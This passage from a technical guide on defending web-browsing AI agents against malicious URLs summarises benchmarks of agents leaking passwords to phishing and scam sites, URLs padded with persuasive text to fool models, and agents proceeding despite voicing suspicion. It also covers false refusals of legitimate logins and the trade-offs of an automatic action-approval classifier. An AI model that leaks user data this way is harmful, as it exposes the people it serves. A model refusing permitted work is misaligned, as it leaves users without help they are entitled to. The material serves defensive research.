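Most names with non-ASCII characters exist because people want to write in their own language. Suzuki and colleagues estimated that 46.5% of these names under .com were in Chinese, 10.6% in Korean and 9.3% in Japanese, followed by German and Turkish. Blocking them all would cause few problems for an agent that reads English software documentation, but it could make an agent useless for someone who buys from small shops in Taiwan.

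Browser makers disagree about how far to restrict the display of non-Latin names to prevent look-alikes. Mozilla set out to treat all languages and scripts equally, and rejected Safari's practice of blocking some scripts from displayed names. It also wanted a name to look the same in every copy of Firefox, because otherwise site owners wouldn't know which customers saw the correct form. Google also argues that showing Punycode or warnings too widely would harm people who don't use Latin letters.

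Punycode makes a name hard for a person to read, but an agent can still fetch the page. Refusing the name makes the page unavailable. A developer can therefore convert all names to Punycode with little downside, and refuse only names that also resemble a protected site.

Even that narrower rule causes false alarms. Suzuki and colleagues' detector flagged `döviz.com`, a working web portal whose name is the Turkish word for foreign currency, because without the accent it matches a popular name. An accented version of a brand's name may also belong to the brand itself, to an impostor or to nobody. In *Funny Accents*, Le Pochat, Van Goethem and Joosen generated 15,276 accented names that the owners of popular sites might want. Anyone could still register 43% of them, and registry rules barred everyone, including the brand's owner, from registering another 9%.

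Developers can reduce the false alarms by considering the domain's ending, as Chrome does. A Cyrillic name is normal under .рф, the Russian ending for Cyrillic names, but deserves more suspicion under .com if it resembles a Latin word. Some registries also restrict which letters they accept. Japan's .jp, for instance, doesn't allow accented Latin letters, so nobody can use them there to imitate an English name.

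People who use non-Latin domain names also get less protection from the detectors. Suzuki and colleagues give the example of 工業大学, Japanese for "institute of technology". Its first character, the kanji 工, looks almost identical to the katakana エ. Browsers allow the two scripts to appear together because Japanese normally mixes them, and in 2019 the researchers found that browsers had no way to identify such an imitation.

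## How well language models judge addresses

All the checks described so far run in ordinary code. A language model could perhaps do some of this work, because it has learned the real domains of many companies and can detect a misspelling or an odd ending. Researchers have tested this by asking a model to judge a URL, or by giving an agent a task that leads to a deceptive site and recording what it does there.

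### Verdicts on a bare URL

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Zero-shot and Few-shot Phishing URL Detection* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Beta could classify single URLs as phishing or legitimate. Half of the 10,000 URLs were phishing. The models were correct 87.5% to 89.1% of the time without examples, and 90.5% to 94.1% when the prompt included six labelled examples.

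Phishing is much rarer in ordinary browsing, so the researchers also tested the models on sets of 1,000 URLs with only ten phishing URLs in each. The published scores imply that Claude, in its worse run, caught nine of the ten but also flagged 118 of the 990 legitimate URLs, so only about 7% of its alarms were correct. Grok, in its better run, also caught nine, with 23 false alarms.

Ten phishing URLs are too few to establish a detection rate, but the false alarms are a serious problem at either level. Grok's better run has a likelihood ratio of about 39, close to the 40 in the worked example for a 30-day age rule, so nearly all of its alarms would be false at that example's base rate. All three models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

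### Reassuring words inside an address

The owner of a malicious site can put any words in the subdomain, path and query, and a model reads those words along with the domain. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) built *MalURLBench*, a set of 61,845 URLs, to test whether such words can get a model to accept a malicious link. They took real malicious sites from public blocklists, added reassuring text to the URLs, and presented them in ten everyday situations, such as tracking a parcel or looking for a job. They counted an attack as successful if the model's written answer accepted the URL.

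The 12 models accepted between 32.9% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 99.9% (Mixtral 8x7B) of the URLs. On average, they accepted 71.5% of the URLs that contained a persuasive phrase, such as a claim that the site was a popular delivery service, and 60.9% of those that contained the name of a well-known site. Kong and colleagues suspect that models have seen the well-known addresses in training, which makes them more likely to reject a familiar name in the wrong place, but they didn't test this explanation.

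These rates probably overstate how often a typical malicious link would succeed. When a model accepted fewer than 10% of the URLs in a situation, the researchers used other models to rewrite the attacks until they worked better. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted about 14% of the URLs before this step. A patient attacker could do the same, but most attackers don't know which model will read their link. The sentence around the link also often called the site "official" or "trusted", so the models' answers don't reflect the URL alone.

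The models were old when the study appeared in January 2026. They included GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, and the newest was a DeepSeek model from September 2025. The researchers scored only text answers, apart from a small demonstration in which Browser Use opened three of the sites. They tested no legitimate URLs, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly.

Kong and colleagues then trained a filter, URLGuard, that decides whether a URL should reach the agent. They started with Llama 2 7B, which had accepted nearly everything, and trained it further on 280 URLs, half malicious and half normal, each with a written reason for its label. The malicious examples all came from the shopping situation, and the researchers tested URLGuard on the other nine situations. Its average acceptance rate was about 17%, compared with 98% for the original model.

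That is a large gain from very little data, but it was uneven. URLGuard accepted none of the malicious URLs in four situations, but it accepted 61% in music recommendations and 70% in weather reports. The test URLs also followed the same general patterns as the training examples. The researchers don't report how often URLGuard made false refusals, which are legitimate requests that a check or an agent declines, so a developer can't tell from the study how many legitimate sites it would block.

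The added words would not have affected code that checks the registrable domain, and the blocklists that supplied the sites would have caught every site.

### Passwords on deceptive login pages

A model's written verdict on a URL doesn't show what it will do with a user's password when it acts as an agent. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, giving them a few browser tools and the login details for 15 fictional services. In the main test, the user supplies a URL and tells the agent to log in to a named service. The test has 256 phishing cases and 256 legitimate ones that are the same except for the deception.

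The researchers recorded what each model submitted instead of relying on the model's description of what it did. They counted a leak if the model submitted any of the user's data to a phishing page, and a false refusal if it submitted nothing to a legitimate page. Every model leaked data, with rates ranging from 19.9% of phishing cases for Claude Sonnet 5 to 76.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. False refusals ranged from 0.1% to 13.7%.

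The phishing cases used eight kinds of deception, with 32 cases of each. The table gives the percentage of cases with a leak for five of them:

| Model | Plain HTTP | Certificate warning | Misspelled name | Look-alike characters | Different ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.5 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 34.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.6 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 15.6 | 43.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.8 | 56.2 | 18.8 | 21.9 | 50.0 |
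| GPT-5-mini | 87.5 | 56.2 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 40.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 87.5 | 50.0 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.3 | 62.5 | 68.7 | 56.2 | 75.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 81.2 | 75.0 | 43.8 | 75.0 |

The other three deceptions were a bare IP address, the service's name in a subdomain of another domain, and a page whose branding didn't match its host.

Look-alike characters fooled most of the models about as often as ordinary misspellings did, and four of the seven models leaked in more than a third of these cases. Using code to compare each name with the real one would have caught every case.

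Ahmed and colleagues treat a destination as authorised only if it is the official host with valid HTTPS, so they count a password sent to the right host over plain HTTP as a leak. Arguably, the password still goes only to the right company unless someone on the network path reads or diverts it, which is a much narrower danger than a page run by a criminal. These cases make up a large part of the better models' totals. Without them, Claude Sonnet 5's leak rate falls from 19.9% to about 10% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 31.2% to about 23%, while Llama's hardly changes.

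The exposure is still real on a hostile network, but software can deal with it instead of the model. Software can refuse plain HTTP or switch to HTTPS, as seven of the eight browser agents in Ukani and colleagues' tests did, and certificate validation handles the certificate warnings. The remaining six deceptions involve a wrong host or a mismatched page, and the models leaked in 12% to 75% of these cases.

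In a second test, the user only asked the agent to sort an inbox, and one of the emails asked for a login. Leaks were less common, at 1.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 14.1% for GPT-5-mini, but the models did not log in on 88.3% and 43.8% of legitimate pages, respectively. Whether this counts as failure is debatable, because the user never asked the agent to log in and might have preferred to do it personally.

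### Official domains, checking tools and cautious requests

In half of the login cases, the model had no record of the service's real domain, and the services were fictional, so the domain wasn't in its training data either. If a made-up bank's page has the bank's name in its host and an unfamiliar ending, nothing in the address shows that the ending is wrong. A model would probably do better with a famous brand, but many real users have accounts with a local bank or clinic that wasn't in the model's training data.

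Ahmed and colleagues tested two ways of supplying the missing information. One gave the model the official domain and told it to compare the two and stop unless they matched exactly. The other gave it a tool that made the comparison, with an instruction to use the tool before entering any credentials. Each cell below gives the percentage of leaks, then the percentage of false refusals:

| Model | No guidance | Official domain and instruction | URL-checking tool |
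|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.2 / 25.5 | 12.5 / 1.0 | 12.5 / 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.9 / 18.8 | 12.0 / 0.0 | 12.5 / 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.1 / 0.0 | 25.0 / 0.5 | 14.1 / 0.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.9 / 25.0 | 22.4 / 1.6 | 18.8 / 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.3 / 14.1 | 20.3 / 7.8 | 20.3 / 1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5 / 3.1 | 54.7 / 0.0 | 39.1 / 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9 / 5.2 | 71.9 / 15.6 | 62.5 / 23.4 |

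Both remedies reduced leaks for every model. Giving GPT-5-mini the official domain cut its leaks from 71.9% to 22.4% and its false refusals from 25.0% to 1.6%. A model that can confirm an address has less reason to refuse a legitimate page. General advice to act safely, given alone, barely changed GPT-5-mini's rates, with 70.3% leaks and 21.9% false refusals.

The remaining 12.5% for the two Claude models is one case in eight, the rate that would result if a model leaked in every plain HTTP case and no others. The instruction and the tool both compare only domains, so neither would rule out an unencrypted page on the right host.

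The smallest models did much worse even with the tool. Llama 3.1 8B still leaked in 62.5% of cases, and its false refusals rose from 5.2% to 23.4%. Model size mattered because the model still decided what to do with the tool's comparison. It would not have mattered if the browser's own code had made the comparison and blocked the form.

Users can also ask the agent to vet the site before logging in. Averaged over all the kinds of guidance, this cut GPT-5-mini's leaks from 59.9% of cases with a neutral request to 9.4%, but raised its refusals of legitimate logins from zero to 46.9%. Claude Sonnet 5's false refusals rose from 1.0% to 51.6%. Some of these refusals are reasonable, because the user had told the agent to log in only if the site was genuine, and half of the time it had no official domain to consult. Gemini 3.6 Flash was an exception, as its leaks fell from 56.2% to 18.8% and it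 made no false refusals.

Comparing a link's domain with the official one works only if the official domain comes from a source that the attacker doesn't control. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 models as email agents that had to decide whether to follow a link. Some of the ten sets of instructions told the model to compare the link's domain with the sender's. The best result with such instructions was 93.7% of phishing emails caught and 3.8% of legitimate ones blocked. But when an attacker registered one domain and used it for both the sender and the link, the two matched, and the detection rate with these instructions fell by up to half.

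The false-refusal rate was low partly because the sender and link matched in 98.4% of the legitimate test emails. In real mail, companies often link to a separate service for documents or meetings. Litvak found that legitimate emails with such links sharply raised false refusals.

In the same study, a model's judgment depended heavily on its instructions. GPT-4o-mini let through fewer than 1% of phishing emails when told to put security first, and 97% when told to put efficiency first. Some models did well with general safety instructions, but their detection rate fell by up to 19 percentage points when more detailed instructions told them to concentrate on particular signs. Litvak concludes that agents probably need tools that provide outside information, such as a domain's age.

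### Finishing the task another way

An agent that refuses a phishing link protects the user's password but may leave a real task undone, such as paying a bill. Ahmed and colleagues therefore ran another test, in which an agent found a phishing email about a task that was really pending. The genuine address was available elsewhere, either as a full login URL in the user's stored account details or as a domain in an older email. The agent succeeded if it logged in at the genuine address without leaking anything to the false one.

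Success rates over 672 cases ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 27.7% for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini also leaked in 10.4% of the cases and left 61.9% unfinished. Opus never leaked, and in the wider set of 768 cases it flagged the request 722 times without logging in. Many users would be happy with that result, since they could then log in themselves, so the 0% success rate makes Opus's performance look worse than it was.

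GPT-5-mini succeeded in 38.1% of cases when the account details contained the genuine site's full URL, but in 17.3% when it had to find the domain in an old email. Developers can therefore help by storing the login URL next to each password. When the models were told to enter data only on an account's official domain, and to go there directly if a message asked for action, Gemini 3.6 Flash's success rate rose from 2.2% to 34.4%, but GPT-5-mini's fell slightly.

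### Suspicion without refusal

Agents sometimes recognise a deceptive site and submit the user's data anyway. Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) measured this in *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*. They built 91 scam sites for a benchmark called Scammer4U and sent four models (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Scout) to them with a made-up user's details. With no privacy guidance, the agents submitted highly sensitive data, such as a social security number or a payment card, in 72.7% of sessions.

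The most demanding instruction told the agent to stop before every submission and ask itself whether the site was safe. This lowered the overall rate to 49.4%. The rate fell from 54.5% to 24.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 82.3% to 77.4% for Llama 4 Scout. Even with this instruction, agents still submitted sensitive data in 35.9% of the sessions in which they had called a site suspicious. Before the study, the researchers had said that if this figure was 10% or lower, they would give up their claim that recognising an attack doesn't reliably stop an agent.

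The agents leaked nothing on ten harmless sites that asked for the same information, so they weren't filling in forms indiscriminately. This result doesn't show how often they completed a legitimate task. Roy and colleagues conclude that a defence should intercept the submission itself, outside the agent's reasoning, because waiting for the agent to voice suspicion would be unreliable.

Companies that sell security products report the same problem. 1Password, which makes a password manager, published its own benchmark for agents that handle email and passwords. The company reports that one of the most capable models typed a real password into a fake login page ten seconds after being asked to check the inbox.

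### Tests of newer models

More recent models do better but have the same weakness. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 scam sites from ones that victims and authorities had reported, and added 53 legitimate sites for comparison. They gave agents ordinary tasks, such as booking a rental or buying a course, and counted an agent as deceived if it took the final step, usually a payment. In a separate run, they asked the same models whether each site was a scam.

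| Model | Deceived during a task | Legitimate tasks completed | Scams recognised when asked | Legitimate sites called scams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 100% | 100% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 100% | 99% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 96% | 99% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 100% | 98% | 6% |

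When asked directly, the models recognised 95% of the sites that had deceived them during a task. In 45% of the episodes in which an agent was deceived, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. Some agents treated the user's spending limit as approval for a fee the site had added.

The agents went ahead on 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but on only 2% of those that asked for a password, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. The 2% figure is much lower than the leak rates for login pages in Ahmed and colleagues' study, but the two studies used different models and different kinds of pages. Wu and colleagues made sure that each scam page showed a clear sign of fraud before the final step, and had to add the sign themselves for about half of the sites. On most of the fake login pages in Ahmed and colleagues' study, only the address was wrong.

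The address played little part in the agents' decisions. Hiding the URL raised the share of deceived agents by only two percentage points, and just 3.2% of the answers that identified a scam cited the URL alone. These results therefore reflect how well models judge a page's content more than how well they judge its address. The agents also made these judgments after requesting the page, which is too late for a pre-fetch check.

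One sentence in the user's request warned that some websites may be scams and told the agent to check before paying or sharing details. Across three models, this sentence cut the share of deceived agents by 24 percentage points from about 25%, and the models still completed 154 of 159 legitimate tasks. This trade-off is much better than the one from cautious requests on login pages, probably because the agents could find evidence on the page once they looked for it. If the address is the only clue, the model still has nothing to compare it with after a warning.

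Agents may not look for outside evidence unless someone tells them to. Wu and colleagues allowed Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash to open a search engine and several services that assess websites, but neither model opened any of them in 100 episodes. Ahmed and colleagues instructed seven models to use the checking tool, and leaks fell for all seven. Developers with a source of outside evidence, such as a domain-age lookup, should therefore have the software consult it before every submission instead of letting the model decide whether to.

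## Combining the checks into one decision

Software that runs several checks has to order them and combine their results into one decision. The order matters because some checks are much slower than others, and some send part of the address to another company before the software has tested it for private data.

### The order of the checks

It makes sense to start with the checks that run on the agent's own machine, then run those that contact other computers. The delays below are rough estimates for an ordinary connection.

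| Step | Likely delay | What others learn | If the check can't finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Parse and normalise the URL | Under 1 ms | Nothing | Refuse |
| 2. Apply hard refusals, such as a forbidden port or an internal IP address | Under 1 ms | Nothing | Refuse |
| 3. Match the allowlist | Under 1 ms | Nothing | Refuse |
| 4. Test the exact address | Under 1 ms locally, up to 100 ms with a remote index | The operator of a remote index sees the URL | Refuse or ask the user |
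| 5. Compare the host with protected names | A few ms | Nothing | Record as unknown |
| 6. Look up the domain's age | Under 1 ms from a cache, up to 1 s from a registry | The registry sees the registrable domain | Record as unknown |
| 7. Query a reputation service | Under 1 ms with a local list, about 200 ms remotely | Between nothing and the full URL | Record as unknown |
| 8. Look up the host and test its IP addresses | 10 to 100 ms | DNS operators, often including the domain's owner, see the host | Refuse |
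| 9. Connect and validate the certificate | 50 to 300 ms | The network sees the host, and the server sees the agent's IP address | Refuse |
| 10. Send the request, and return to step 1 for any redirect | Depends on the site | The site sees the full URL | Refuse |

If the model has put the user's password in an address, step 4 should stop the request before any outside company sees it. If the software queried a reputation service before that step, it could send the password to that service. Sending only the registrable domain avoids this, but the service then can't tell a hostile page on `pages.dev` from harmless pages on the same domain.

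Steps 5 to 7 should not block a site just because data are missing, since they are missing for many legitimate sites. But the software shouldn't treat a missing result as a pass either, because an attacker can choose a country-code domain whose registry doesn't publish registration dates.

An agent with a strict allowlist gains little from running steps 5 to 7 on every fetch. Its developer can run them when someone adds an entry, and repeat the age lookup every few weeks to catch lapsed domains. An agent that browses the open web can instead use its allowlist to exempt known sites from these three steps.

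Caching removes much of the delay. A task that opens 100 pages on 20 unfamiliar domains needs only 20 age lookups, which would add about 10 seconds at half a second each. The software can query the reputation service at the same time.

### Hard rules and scores

A hard rule works well for faults that are rare in legitimate requests or that make later checks unreliable, such as a URL that the software can't parse. Domain age and look-alike names work better as parts of a score, because many legitimate sites are new or have names similar to others. A language model's assessment of the URL, if a developer uses one at all, also works better in a score, because every model that Kong and colleagues tested accepted some malicious URLs.

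The score should never override a hard refusal. Otherwise, an outsider could use an old domain and a valid certificate to get a URL accepted even though it points to an internal IP address. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that follows this principle when screening sources for research agents. The system rates each source from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, authority and timeliness and averages the ratings. If it flags the URL or the content as malicious, it replaces the average with the lowest score.

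Too many hard rules make an agent difficult to use. If each of five independent rules wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate requests, together they refuse about 4.9%. A developer can reduce this rate by having a second check review the first check's refusals, but the second check will also allow some dangerous requests.

Anthropic measured this trade-off in Claude Code's auto mode, where a model approves or blocks actions, including web fetches, in place of the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a fast filter blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower review of the blocked actions reduced this to 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases, and from 1.8% to 5.7% in 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, some of which put credentials in a URL.

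### Multiplying the evidence

A score can combine signals by multiplying the prior odds by each signal's likelihood ratio. The following figures are hypothetical:

- 1 in 1,000 addresses is malicious, which gives odds of 1 to 999.
- A domain less than 30 days old has a likelihood ratio of 40.
- A look-alike name has a likelihood ratio of 50.

If an address has both signals, the calculation is:

(1 / 999) × 40 × 50 ≈ 2.0, which is a probability of about 67%

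A valid certificate hardly changes the probability that the address is malicious. If 95% of malicious addresses and 98% of legitimate ones have a valid certificate, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.98 ≈ 0.97, and the probability falls from 67% to 66%.

The 67% is probably too high, because multiplying the ratios assumes that the signals are independent among malicious addresses and among legitimate ones, and often they aren't. For example, a company launching a product may register a new domain that contains its brand name, so a legitimate address that triggers the look-alike check is more likely to be new than other legitimate addresses are.

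Suppose 80% of malicious look-alikes are new, and 10% of legitimate ones. Once the software knows that a name is a look-alike, the ratio for a new domain is therefore 0.80 / 0.10 = 8 instead of 40:

(1 / 999) × 50 × 8 ≈ 0.40, which is a probability of about 29%

Developers with enough labelled data can measure how often signals occur together. Without such data, it is safer to count only the strongest of several related signals, or to reduce the ratios of the others.

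The threshold for refusing an address depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If loading a malicious page does ten times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one, the software should refuse when the probability that the page is malicious exceeds about 9% (odds of 1 to 10). A new domain alone (3.8%) or a look-alike name alone (4.8%) would stay below that threshold, but the two together would exceed it, even at 29%.

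### Six addresses

The next table applies the main checks to six addresses. All six use HTTPS on the usual port and lead to public IP addresses, so none breaks a hard rule. In every column, "Yes" means the address passes.

| Address | On the allowlist | In a public index | Domain at least 30 days old | No look-alike found | Valid certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved documentation page | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
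| New phishing domain that imitates no brand in its name | No | Probably not | No | Yes | Yes |
| Homograph registered a year ago | No | Possibly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hostile page on a free hosting platform | No | Possibly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Phishing page on a hacked old site | No | Possibly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approved site that redirects to a new domain | Yes, then no | Yes, then probably not | Yes, then no | Yes | Yes |

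A strict allowlist stops all the hostile addresses if the software also checks the redirect's destination. On the open web, the age check catches the new phishing domain and the look-alike check catches the homograph. With the 9% threshold, neither signal is enough to refuse a page, so the agent would need a more cautious way to open these pages.

The hosting-platform page and the hacked site both pass the certificate, age and look-alike checks, so the score rates them as slightly safer than an average address. If look-alike names make up 5% of malicious addresses and 0.1% of legitimate ones, and the other figures are the hypothetical ones from this section and the domain-age example, passing all three checks lowers the probability that an address is malicious from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,800. Recording the age of hosting-platform pages as unknown removes most of this false reassurance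 for those pages, but not for the hacked site.

Free hosting and hacked sites may together account for about half of all phishing pages. Free hosting made up about 45% of the phishing scans in PhiShark2026, but 24% of attacks between May 2023 and April 2024 in the Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Landscape Studies*. If 23% of the remaining pages are on hacked sites, as Interisle's figures for domains suggest, the combined share is between 41% and 58%.

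Adding more signals of the same kind won't close this gap. Nowak and colleagues measured how strongly URL and certificate features were associated with phishing and with free hosting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strongest association was 0.54 for free hosting and 0.31 for phishing. A score that adds several of these features may therefore mostly detect the hosting platform rather than phishing. Strutt and Piscitello point out that some platforms offer AI tools that can produce near-copies of a brand's pages, with working login forms.

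### Reputation services

A reputation service can detect a hostile page on an old domain if it has already identified that page. Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026), in *ReDence*, measured how often this happens with new scams. They found candidate sites through newly issued certificates between 1 and 28 October 2026, and manually confirmed 4,042 as scams. They then visited each site repeatedly for a week with four protection services:

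| Service | Warned at first | Warned within a week |
|---|---|---|
| Google Safe Browsing | 16.3% | 33.0% |
| Microsoft SmartScreen | 15.2% | 31.3% |
| Malwarebytes Browser Guard | 16.0% | 38.4% |
| Norton Safe Web | 20.1% | 46.1% |

Together, the four services initially warned about only 27.5% of the sites. The later figures may be higher than usual because Kaur and colleagues reported every site to the services as soon as they identified it.

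At least one service detected 61.2% of sites that steal passwords and other login details, compared with 17.4% of other scams, such as fake shops and investment sites. Safe Browsing's median delay was about 30 hours for sites that impersonated banks and about four days for fraudulent shops. An agent that opens a link soon after an email arrives could easily do so before a warning appears.

The sample probably contains few pages on free hosting platforms, because their wildcard certificates hide individual sites. An older study, *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024), suggests that Safe Browsing's coverage there can be very poor. It checked the addresses of PDF files that lure readers into clicking links against Safe Browsing, which listed 0.4% of them and apparently none on well-known, reputable domains.

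Combining many services helps but doesn't remove the delay. *PhishLumos* (2025) found 77,391 suspected phishing URLs by searching for pages related to known campaigns. At least one of about 90 security engines later flagged 80.5% of them, leaving nearly a fifth unflagged. Public blocklists also differ greatly in speed. In *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025), one list added domains a median of 64 days after the APWG detected them.

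A warning from a reputable service is a good reason to refuse an address, but the lack of one is very weak evidence of safety. If Safe Browsing misses 83.7% of new scams and almost never lists a legitimate site, the lack of a warning has a likelihood ratio of about 0.84. This lowers the probability that a site is a scam from 1 in 1,000 to only about 1 in 1,200.

### URL detectors for agents

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*, tested a combined defence for AI search engines. They collected 46 answers that cited malicious sites without a warning. A GPT-4.1 agent then reviewed each answer, used a detector on the URLs, and added warnings. The researchers compared three detectors on the URLs in these answers, of which 83 were malicious:

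- **XGBoost** is a conventional classifier, which the researchers trained on 15 features of the URL.
- **PhishLLM** uses a language model to identify the brand a page imitates and whether the page asks for credentials.
- **HtmlLLM** gives the URL and the page's HTML code to GPT-4.1.

| Defence | Malicious URLs caught | Alarms that were correct | Risky answers given a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | – | – | 37.0% |
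| PhishLLM | 2.4% | 22.2% | 26.1% |
| XGBoost | 100% | 50.0% | 100% |
| HtmlLLM | 80.7% | 83.8% | 78.3% |

XGBoost detected every malicious URL, but the figures imply that it also flagged about two thirds of the harmless ones, which gives it a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5. HtmlLLM flagged about 11% of the harmless URLs, for a ratio of about 7.5. If 1 in 1,000 URLs were malicious, fewer than 1% of HtmlLLM's alarms would be correct. PhishLLM did poorly partly because about half of the malicious URLs in the test weren't phishing.

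HtmlLLM also can't serve as a pre-fetch check, because it has to download the page. Luo and colleagues recommend running it in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine.

A detector that uses only the URL can do worse than chance. Kaur and colleagues tested URLNet, a neural network that classifies URLs by their characters and words, on 1,551 scam sites and 1,500 harmless ones. It caught 19% of the scams, and its published scores imply that it flagged about 36% of the harmless sites. Their own system, ReDence, caught 98% of the scams and wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless sites. But ReDence explores each site and fills in forms with invented details, which takes a median of 44 seconds. Such a system is better suited to vetting sites for an allowlist than to checking every fetch.

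Several companies now sell URL scores to agent developers, but there seems to be no independent test of them. Entropy0's *Your AI Agent Is One Bad URL Away From Being Compromised* describes a service that combines domain age, look-alike names, certificate patterns and blocklists in about 200 ms. It returns one of four verdicts: proceed, proceed with caution, sandbox or deny.

Entropy0's sample code shows how an integration can weaken such a service. The code sends the full URL to the company, including any private data in the query. It blocks only a "deny" verdict, so on a "sandbox" verdict it logs a warning and fetches the URL anyway. It would also fetch the URL if the service returned an error message without a verdict. The code uses JavaScript's standard fetch function, which follows redirects without checking the new URLs.

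Another product, Unphurl, combines seven kinds of evidence, including the address's redirect behaviour, which it presumably examines by requesting the address. That request could deliver private data to an outsider, so the agent's software should test the exact address before passing it to Unphurl. According to PolicyLayer's *check_urls*, Unphurl's batch tool may wait up to five minutes for results on unfamiliar URLs.

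### When the result is uncertain

If the checks don't settle whether an address is safe, the software can refuse it, ask a person, or fetch it with restrictions. A refusal does little harm if the agent can find the same information elsewhere. In Claude Code's auto mode, the model receives the reason for a refusal and can try a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user. If no user is available, it ends the session.

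Asking a person to approve every uncertain address works badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary approval prompts. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic system blocked 89% of the same commands.

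The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was promoting the automatic system, so careful users might do better. But a deceptive web address may be even harder to recognise than a dangerous command. In the study by Kaur and colleagues, trained reviewers had up to two minutes to investigate each site and recognised 37 of 60 scams. They mistook ten for legitimate sites and couldn't decide about the other 13. A user who sees only an address in an approval prompt has much less information than those reviewers had.

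People consider requests more carefully when they get fewer of them and each covers a larger decision. Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the model proposes. Some of those rejections are probably unrelated to safety. Still, a developer could have the agent list the sites it expects to need before it starts, and ask the user to approve the list once. The agent could then prompt the user again only for actions such as entering a password on a new site.

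If a task only requires reading, the software can avoid both the refusal and the prompt by opening the page in a restricted session like the one suggested for new domains, with no private data, forms or downloads. The session should also have no access to internal addresses, and the URL must still pass the exact-address test.

A separate model can then read the page without access to the user's conversation or any tools. If the user wants a price, the software can require this model to return a number, which leaves little room for injected instructions. A summary needs free text, which could still carry hostile instructions to the main agent, so the software should apply every check again to the agent's later requests. If a model helps decide whether to allow those requests, it shouldn't read the page. In Anthropic's auto mode, for example, the model that approves actions sees the user's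 messages and the proposed actions but not the content of fetched pages.
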